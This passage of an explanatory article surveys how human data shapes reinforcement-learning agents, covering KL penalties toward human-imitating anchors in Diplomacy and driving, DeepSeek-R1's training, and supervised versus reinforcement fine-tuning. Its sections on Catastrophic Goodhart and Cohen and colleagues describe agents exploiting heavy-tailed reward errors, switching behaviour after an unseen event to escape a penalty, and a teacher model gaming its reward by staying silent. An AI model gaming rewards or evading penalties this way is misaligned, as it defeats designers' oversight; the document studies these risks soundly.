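| Diplodocus-Low (weaker penalty in training) | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error. Each agent played 50 games against people, which Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge is too few to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans, or even that it beats BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to explain by chance. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

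The researchers also tracked how well the agents predicted human moves during training, which the AlphaGo and AlphaStar tests had not done. DORA moved away from human play, as did DNVI, a similar agent that started from the human-trained policy but had no penalty to keep it there. Diplodocus-High became much stronger and still predicted human moves well. In this game, continuing to penalise departures from human play preserved it, which starting from a human-trained policy alone had not done.

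### Driving

Driving depends heavily on conventions that are hard to write fully into a reward. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) rewarded simulated cars only for reaching their destination, with a reward of 1. Cars that crashed or left the road were removed. They trained an anchor policy on 30 minutes of recorded human driving, then trained agents in self-play on 200 traffic scenes with a small penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \Vert \pi)$.

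The agents were tested on 10,000 new scenes. In one test, an agent controlled a single car while all the other cars repeated the recorded movements of human drivers.

| Agent | Reached its destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play without a penalty | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

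When every car in a scene used the same policy, the two self-play agents' collision rates were closer, at 8.9% and 6.4%. Most of the penalty's benefit therefore appeared only when the agent encountered human behaviour. In the videos, the penalised agent stayed farther from other cars and seemed to anticipate them better.

The human actions were reconstructed imperfectly from the recordings, so they sent cars off the road in more than 12% of cases. The penalised agent copied some of these errors, but left the road in only 2% to 4% of cases in the training scenes. It still left the road more often than the agent without a penalty, and a heavier penalty made this worse.

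In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea with a much faster simulator. Their agents practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and now lost a point for colliding or leaving the road. The researchers counted only collisions the agent caused.

| Agent | Human data | Collisions caused | Left the road | Reached its destination safely |
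|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without a penalty | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With 30 minutes of human data, the penalised agents caused two thirds fewer collisions, and 30 hours of data did no better. Overall success barely changed, because the penalised agents left the road more often. Their collisions were much less severe. With the penalty, 2.0% involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with 23.3% without it. The penalised agents also no longer rushed to their destinations, taking 64 steps on average instead of 38.

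The quality of the anchor seems to matter more than the amount of data behind it. On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, the penalty raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data, and more data did not raise it further. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a large imitation model trained on a full driving dataset as the anchor, and also rewarded the agent for each action to which the model gave a high probability. In that paper's version of the test, self-play alone scored 0.710, the earlier human-penalty method 0.716 and the new method 0.741. The large model scored 0.766, but the trained agent was up to 50 times smaller and ran about 10 times faster.

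All these tests used recordings or simple rule-based drivers in place of people. A recorded driver doesn't react to the agent, so it may run into it from behind. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues' penalised agents caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases, although some of those were practically unavoidable. Nobody yet knows how much of the improvement would carry over to real roads.

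Researchers have used similar penalties to build better stand-ins for human players. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests new agents by pairing them with four artificial partners. These partners first learned to imitate human games, then improved through reinforcement learning with a penalty that kept them close to human conventions.

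### When the reward can be wildly wrong

So far the anchor has helped because the agent's estimates or reward were imperfect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty cannot always contain such errors. They write the agent's reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is what the designers want and $X$ is an error. Whether the penalty can contain the error depends on how often $X$ is extremely large.

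A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. Suppose that, under the anchor policy, the reward exceeds a large number $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and that these extreme rewards are all errors. A reward above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion attempts. An agent that gets such a reward in 1% of its attempts, and otherwise copies the anchor, raises its average reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the anchor is only about 0.15 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If it instead gets a reward above a million in one attempt per 100,000, its average reward still rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

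So the agent can gain a huge reward with almost no penalty. Because it behaves exactly like the anchor nearly all the time, it gets no better at what the designers want.

With a light tail, this trick requires a large KL divergence. If the probability of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$, both versions would require about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of $V$, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes $V$ grow without bound. They doubt that the error is independent of $V$ in practice.

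To see whether the danger is real, they examined two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but using the best example 1% of the time would have taken more than 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny share of possible texts, so it cannot rule out worse cases.

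The simplest remedy is a reward with fixed limits. A result of +1 or −1 in Go or chess cannot have a heavy tail, and neither can the driving rewards above, so this objection does not apply to them. Limits can cause problems when extreme outcomes matter. For example, capped rewards would give a trading program no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Another remedy is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence

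$$D_\alpha(\pi \Vert \tau) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \sum_a \pi(a)^{\alpha}\,\tau(a)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

which punishes large increases in the probability of rare actions much more severely. With $\alpha = 2$, the two tricks above would cost about 11.5 and 18.4 instead of 0.15 and 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails, though that family doesn't include tails as heavy as the one in this example.

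Developers can also correct the reward itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that training on an ordinary learned reward went much better with a KL penalty. The penalty was unnecessary when the reward model had been trained not to overrate unfamiliar answers.

A flawed reward can still be useful if the agent stays close enough to its starting point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this, in which a reward with only a little information about what people want can still improve on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests when to expect improvement. Under a strong penalty, the change in true value is roughly $1/\lambda$ times the covariance between estimated and true values, taken over the actions the anchor would choose. The agent therefore improves if its estimates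 tend to be right about the actions people ordinarily take. In the three-move example with a bad move C, the covariance was slightly negative, so even the strongly penalised agent did slightly worse than people.

### When the anchor is only a guess

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raise an objection that applies even to rewards with fixed limits. The penalty compares the agent with an anchor, which is a prediction of what people would do, rather than with the people the designers trust. Imitation learning makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{people} \Vert \text{anchor})$ small, and the penalty keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent} \Vert \text{anchor})$ small, but neither limits how far the agent is from people. If people would never do something, but the anchor gives it a 1% chance because it has seen too few similar cases, an agent can do it 1% of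 the time without any penalty, even though its divergence from people would be infinite.

This matters most in new situations, where a cautious predictor should keep many possibilities open. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For every hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ and then predicts that people will pursue the agent's reward. If $E$ has never happened, no data can distinguish the two. The second hypothesis needs a slightly longer program, so it has less weight, but its weight stays above zero.

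An agent can therefore wait for $E$ and then switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The upper limit on the total KL divergence depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the reward and the event. It does not depend on how much longer the agent will act, or directly on how much human data the predictor has seen. If the limit is 20 bits (about 14 nats) and $\lambda = 0.1$, the total penalty for switching is at most about 1.4 units of reward. A gain of 0.01 per step would make up for that within about 140 steps.

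As the amount of human data increases, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes harder to describe, but only extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem leads to a bad outcome only if very high reward is undesirable and the agent is capable enough to find the policy that earns it. The ideal predictor is also impossible to compute. The agent is penalised only once for switching policies because this predictor uses the agent's past actions, so it starts to predict the new behaviour after the switch. The anchors in the driving experiments used only the current scene, so an agent that departed from them would generally keep being penalised.

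To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher whose reward depended on how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. The original model, Mixtral, served as the anchor. They first tried an ordinary penalty but could not find a suitable strength. Either the agent found a strategy that earned so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. They then gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation.

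With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the anchor assigned a higher probability to further silences. A separate language model judged the original teacher better in 89% of comparisons. The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple behaviour that real teachers would hardly ever show but to which an imitator assigns some probability. It does not show that policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple, which the theorem also relies on.

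Rings of stones in Go are a milder version of the same problem. The reward is correct, but the value estimate is wrong, and the human games used to train the anchor policy contain few similar positions. A penalty for moving away from a policy like Ju and colleagues' human-trained convolutional network would keep a program close to moves that also lose the ring.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about what people would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of the hypotheses is correct, the anchor never overstates how likely people are to take an action, so an agent that stays close to the anchor is guaranteed to stay at least as close to human behaviour. Where the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability.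 In theory, these requests become rare over time.

No one knows how to compute this anchor efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained imitators might approximate it. They hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the imitators might share the same weakness, as independently trained Go programs did with large rings of stones.

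## Do language-model agents benefit from starting with human data?

Large language models start with far more human data than any game-playing agent. Developers usually train them in three stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. This is behaviour cloning applied to human writing, and it initialises the network for the later stages. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the network in the same way on demonstrations, which are questions paired with good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program or a learned reward model scores them.

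During reinforcement learning, developers often add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model from the start of this stage. The penalty therefore helps preserve what the model learned from human text and the demonstrations. Developers can also train without the demonstrations, which makes it possible to see what they contribute.

### Reinforcement learning straight after pretraining

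*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models built on the same pretrained network, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because the researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. DeepSeek-R1 combined reinforcement learning with training on supervised examples.

R1-Zero practised on problems with answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics, programming and science. It earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for marking off its reasoning in the required format. Nothing in the reward judged the reasoning itself. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the rest of the group:

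$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The method, called GRPO, resembles PPO but uses the group's average reward instead of a learned value estimate. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has a reward of 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

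The model therefore has to be right occasionally before it can improve. At the start, it solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. If it has a 15.6% chance of solving a question, a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer about 93% of the time. If its chance is one in a thousand, this falls to 1.6%. A network with random weights would almost never write a readable answer, let alone a correct one.

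By the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning, although it had not been trained on supervised examples of checking its work.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, R1-Zero still relied heavily on human data. Its base network had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. The researchers believe this training is why the network could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

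The KL penalty did little to keep R1-Zero close to human writing. Its strength was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run. This limited how fast the model changed but not how much it could change overall. Its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within an answer, which did not lower its reward as long as the final answer was correct.

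### Adding supervised examples

To make R1's output more readable, the researchers began its training with a few thousand worked solutions. People contributed more to the style of these solutions than to the mathematics. R1-Zero generated the solutions, and software kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, another model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results.

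After training on these examples, the model went through a round of reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the base network again on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems that the model from the previous round had solved, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. A second round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | After first examples | After first reinforcement learning | After 800,000 examples | R1 |
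|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

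The first examples made the model much better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, a decline the researchers attribute to the small dataset. The final R1 scored much higher than R1-Zero on programming contests and general requests, but its scores on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions stayed below R1-Zero's.

Those two results fit the suspicion that examples narrow what a model explores, but different limits on answer length may also have contributed. Late in R1-Zero's training, the researchers doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens, and its performance jumped. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, the limit stayed at 32,768.

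The researchers also rewarded R1 for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. To test how this reward affected performance, they trained a smaller model (7 billion weights) with and without it. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and programming scores were slightly lower.

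### What happens when the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether supervised examples and reinforcement learning teach a model different rules, which DeepSeek's scores do not show. They changed the task after training. In a card game, the model had to write an expression equal to 24 using the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the values each time. In a navigation task, the model followed route instructions through city streets. It chose compass directions in training and turns such as "left" or "slightly right" in the test.

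The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with supervised learning. They then continued with either more supervised training or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute for each. They also tested changes in appearance by training on black cards and testing on red ones, or training in New York and testing in other cities.

| What changed | Starting point | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
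|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (cards described in text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values (pictures of cards) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Type of directions (streets described in text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Type of directions (street photographs) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The two rows on directions give the share of individual steps that were correct, and the others give the share of tasks solved. Supervised training lowered the score in every row and reinforcement learning raised it, although the model trained with reinforcement learning still failed 85% of the text card games with new values. A program also checked each answer, reported errors and let the model try again. In the text card game, reinforcement learning raised the score under new values by 5.99 points with ten checks, but by only 0.48 with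 one.

Reinforcement learning still needed some supervised training first. Without it, the base model wrote rambling answers from which the program could not extract a solution, so it earned no useful reward and every run failed. Too much supervised training was also harmful, because reinforcement learning could not correct a model that had overfitted to the examples and kept using the old card values.

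### Did imitation itself cause the failure?

The prompts in the supervised examples always gave the same card values, so "use the values in the prompt" and "count every face card as 10" led to the same answers, just as "go to the coin" and "move right" did in CoinRun. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested which rule the models had learned, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In some tests, the prompt gave new rules but the scoring used the old ones. In most cases, the models did about as well on these as on ordinary puzzles. They could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied.

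Lin and colleagues corrected this with data augmentation. In Sokoban, they replaced the names of the four directions with random words in each example and explained the words in the prompt. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. The models became much better at following unfamiliar instructions, and their scores on the fake tests fell sharply, which was the desired result.

Varying the training prompts let the agents handle new instructions, and adding worked reasoning to the examples greatly improved results on harder puzzles, such as larger Sokoban grids or five-card hands. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. But the worked reasoning came from a model already trained on each task with reinforcement learning.

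Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the amount of data mattered too. They trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve sets of questions outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct answer per question produced a lower average, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per question.

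Supervised training nearly matched reinforcement learning when it used as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. Adding roughly 98,000 wrong attempts closed the gap, perhaps because many of them contained correct steps. Training on the best dataset produced a model that generalised better than the one trained by reinforcement learning. That dataset took 90% of its attempts from the reinforcement-learning model and 10% from a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods, which the trained models then used to answer questions in other subjects.

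Much of the failure that Chu and colleagues observed therefore seems to come from narrow examples, and less of it from imitation itself. This does not tell us how well human demonstrations would work, because a search program solved Lin and colleagues' Sokoban puzzles and models wrote the reasoning in both replies. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and reflection that a model needs to learn. People could write these steps down, but neither reply tested such examples.

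### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Training on a new task can also erase a model's earlier abilities, including those learned from human text. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can. They then tested abilities outside this training, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model, and opening and closing drawers for the robot.

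Reinforcement learning improved a language model on the new task and barely changed its scores on the old tests, even without a KL penalty. With supervised training, the model could reach similar scores on the new task only by losing much more of its earlier ability, and it lost the most when trained on mathematics.

Forgetting depended on how much training had changed the model, measured by the KL divergence of the original model from the trained one on the new task. In a small experiment with image classifiers, this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method, compared with 71% for the language models.

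Reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised training does because the model learns from answers it already tends to give. In the small experiment, the network saw a handwritten digit and was correct if it named any digit of the same parity. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network answers "4" with probability 0.5, "8" with probability 0.1 and some odd digit with probability 0.4. Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "8" equally. The nearest policy that is always right drops the odd digits and keeps the ratio between "4" and "8", so their probabilities become about 0.83 and 0.17. Its KL divergence from the original is $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.51. A supervised dataset that labels every even digit "8" is equally correct, but training the network to match it gives a divergence of $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.3.

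Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions and with a reward that is either 0 or 1, reinforcement learning converges on the always-correct policy closest to its starting point. Supervised training can do the same with suitable data. With labels chosen to minimise divergence from the starting policy, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Demonstrations therefore cause less forgetting if they resemble what the model would already write. Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern for generalisation, where answers from a close relative of the model worked better than answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B.

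In StarCraft and Diplomacy, however, reinforcement learning needed a penalty to keep the benefits of a policy trained on human games. One likely reason is that those agents trained for much longer against changing opponents, so they had no fixed set of correct answers to settle on. *DeepSeek-R1* also notes that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models and do not know why a larger divergence causes more forgetting.

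### A language model that plays Go

In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a general language model called LoGos to play Go and explain its moves. They sampled 10 million positions from more than 5 million games by professionals and strong amateurs. The judgements about moves came from the Go program KataGo rather than from the human players. KataGo listed ten candidate moves for each position, with likely continuations and the chances of winning. A template turned this information into text that discussed several moves and chose the best.

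The researchers mixed these examples with 100,000 Go commentaries and with worked solutions in mathematics, programming and other subjects. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 base models on the mixture and then trained them with reinforcement learning. The reward was higher for moves that KataGo ranked highly and for accurate estimates of the chance of winning.

They tested the models on 1,000 positions, counting a move as correct if it was among KataGo's candidates.

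| Program | Moves counted as correct |
|---|---|
| LoGos, 32 billion weights | 88.6% |
| KataGo's human-trained network, 9 dan setting | 87.8% |
| KataGo's human-trained network, 1 dan setting | 79.7% |
| KataGo's human-trained network, 18 kyu setting | 67.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B base model | 1.5% |

This test is too lenient to support Ma and colleagues' description of LoGos as comparable to professional players. A program that always chose KataGo's tenth-best candidate would get a perfect score but lose many games. Even a program that imitates a beginner gets two thirds of the moves right.

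Without the Go examples, no model reached the 18 kyu score after reinforcement learning, not even those that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The smaller model stayed below 50% when the examples gave only the best move, without the discussion. Training on the Go data twice instead of once gave a better start but a worse final result, another sign that too much supervised training can limit what reinforcement learning achieves.

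Learning Go had little effect on the model's performance in other subjects. After fine-tuning with all 10 million Go examples, a model scored 97.4% on a standard mathematics test and 60.6% on graduate-level science, compared with 97.0% and 61.9% without any Go examples. The fine-tuning data also included other subjects, which probably helped prevent forgetting.

LoGos was better at choosing moves than at explaining them. Strong amateurs reviewed 226 of its answers and judged 218 of the moves correct. Of the explanations for those 218 moves, they judged 121 correct, 60 ambiguous and 37 wrong. Some explanations misused Go terms, and others were too vague to judge, such as a remark that an opening move builds influence.

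LoGos's training and test positions came from human games, so they can't have included many large rings. If KataGo misjudged any of those rings while labelling the data, LoGos would have learned the wrong answer.

### Judging the same chess position twice

LoGos initially received only a list of the moves played, and its accuracy fell as games got longer. Adding a grid of the current board largely solved the problem. Other language models can be much more sensitive to how a position is written. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six general models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate chess positions and then equivalent versions of them.

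In the hardest test, they removed the pawns, which can move in only one direction, and turned the board by 180 degrees. This should not change who is winning. Yet the most consistent model's evaluations of the original and turned boards were within three pawns' worth of each other in only 10.6% of 500 pairs, and the least consistent model's were in 1.6%.

The models declined to evaluate rotated positions 1,367 times in total, compared with 355 times for the same positions before rotation. In 818 answers about rotated positions, a model claimed that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. The models were evidently misreading the board before they tried to evaluate the position.

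The test used a standard notation that lists the pieces row by row, starting from Black's side. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models learned this notation from ordinary game records, where Black's pieces usually come first, and had trouble with a board that reversed the pattern. The researchers suggest that language models should train on rotated and reflected boards, as AlphaGo Zero did, but they have not tested this.

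The models did better when the researchers swapped the colours, mirrored the board from left to right or described the position in sentences. Even so, 13.0% to 40.9% of the pairs with ordinary scores differed by more than three pawns, depending on the model.

Some of the failures under rotation may come from the unusual positions, which the researchers made by playing random moves and then deleting the pawns. In 223 of the 500 pairs, castling was also possible before the rotation but not after it. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first, and all six date from 2025, so current models may be more consistent.

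### Where recent findings conflict

Researchers disagree about whether supervised examples help reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that these examples help mainly when the base model is weak and can harm a strong one. It also cites work in which several ways of combining supervised examples with reinforcement learning did worse than reinforcement learning alone.

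The experiments above mostly fit this pattern if "weak" means weak at the particular task. DeepSeek-V3-Base could already solve some mathematics problems, so it could learn from rewards immediately. The Llama model in the card game could not produce answers that a program could grade. The Qwen models were good at mathematics but knew too little Go to benefit much from practice alone.

The survey also reports disagreement over what the examples teach. In one experiment, as few as ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning, which suggests that it mainly learned a format. Other researchers argue that examples can extend what a model can do. The Go results support this view, because models that already knew how to write out long reasoning still needed examples about Go.

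The experiments on generalisation differ so much that their results are hard to compare. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning and that another well-known comparison used fairly short training. It adds that many studies measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is separate from whether it can handle something new. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the first and Chu and colleagues the second, so overturning one finding need not affect the other. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better in models that process both images and text, but tries to close the gap by filtering the supervised data.

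There is even less evidence for agents that carry out long tasks. According to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers mostly test reinforcement learning methods for such agents on tasks similar to those in training. It is therefore still unclear how well these agents transfer to unfamiliar environments.

Human recordings can help an agent in such tasks without further training. *Environment Maps* (2026) gave agents recordings of people working in software such as GitLab, a site for managing code, as reference material. On 633 tasks that no recording covered, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 23.1%, so the recordings evidently gave the agents useful knowledge of how the software worked, beyond solutions they could copy. Success on these tasks reached 26.9% when the agents instead received a structured map of the software built from the recordings. On the 179 tasks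 that a recording covered, raw recordings raised success only from 19.6% to 24.0%, while the map raised it to 33.0%.

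## What does staying close to human play cost?

An agent that learns from people may pick up their limits along with their skill. The clearest measurement of this comes from Go, where DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, trained similar networks on human games and on self-play and compared them.

### One design, trained two ways

AlphaGo started from a policy that imitated human players. AlphaGo Zero, introduced in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), started from random play and, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), needed only the rules and no expert data. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network similar to AlphaGo Zero's on games by strong players on the KGS server and used the same tree search with both networks. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book on how such programs work, describes the results.

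| Measure | Network trained on human games | Network trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Ahead for about 20 hours, then levelled off near 3,500 Elo | Rose above 4,000 Elo |
| Predicting who won professional games | Better for about 15 hours | Better after that |
| Predicting experts' moves | Better throughout | Worse throughout |

A lead of 500 Elo points means winning about 95% of games. The book explains the last row by the self-play network's strength, since the network predicted the best move while the experts had often played a weaker one. That is probably only part of the reason, because many positions have several good moves, and a network trained without human games won't necessarily choose the same ones people do.

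The human-trained network in this comparison had no self-play training, so the comparison shows how much an agent loses by stopping at imitation. An agent that starts from imitation and then improves through self-play may lose much less. The nearest test is AlphaGo Master, which started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training. But Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that earlier versions of AlphaGo also used some hand-designed inputs and judged positions partly by playing out fast, random games. Either difference could account for some of Master's losses.

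AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, is the most famous result and the hardest to interpret. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48. *Neural Networks for Chess* attributes much of the gain to a better network design, in which shortcuts carry information past each block of layers. The score is therefore weak evidence of how training on human games affects play.

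### Corner sequences old and new

Go players memorise joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that usually give both sides a fair result. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* reports that AlphaGo Zero discovered the joseki that people are taught and later came to prefer several of its own. A DeepMind spokesperson said in Scientific American's *AI versus AI* that these variants were previously unknown.

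Self-play can drop an opening over even a tiny disadvantage, so an opening that AlphaGo Zero dropped is not necessarily bad. *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, the Go site 361points' study of the published games, says that Zero may have avoided one corner pattern because it rated the pattern as bad for Black or as just slightly inferior.

Earlier versions of AlphaGo also broke with convention, even though they started from human games. DeepMind gives the example of the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player takes a small corner territory at once and lets the opponent build strength outside it. The move proved sound, and professionals soon adopted it.

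The Economist reports that AlphaGo Zero took longer than expected to master ladders, which human beginners meet in their first lessons. A little human knowledge, such as KataGo's ladder inputs, would have let it learn them with much less practice.

### The case against human knowledge

Silver and Hassabis argued that AlphaGo Zero was stronger because human knowledge no longer constrained it. They added that this knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems.

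Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made a more general version of this argument in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that when researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, it usually improves quickly but then stops improving. Meanwhile, computing power keeps getting cheaper, and simpler methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, eventually overtake the program. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should build programs that can make discoveries, rather than build in what people have already discovered.

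The strength curves in DeepMind's comparison follow this pattern closely: the human-trained network was ahead on the first day and had stopped improving by the end of the second. However, Sutton's argument is about how well a method does overall as computing power grows, and more self-play can make a program stronger without making it safer against an adversary. KataGo's weakness with rings persisted despite a great deal of extra computing in both training and search.

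In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton applied the argument to current AI systems. They wrote that in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, developers have used up most of the best human data or soon will, and that imitation cannot produce new discoveries. They want agents to learn mainly by interacting with the world over long periods.

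Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on a person's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its effects. If the person underrates a good idea, the agent learns to avoid it. They would rather reward measured consequences, such as a student's exam results. They acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

Evidence from language models partly supports this argument. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to check its own reasoning without worked examples, and on some tests it beat the version trained with them. But it could begin learning this way only because its base network had already learned from trillions of words of mostly human text.

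### Where human data is worth having

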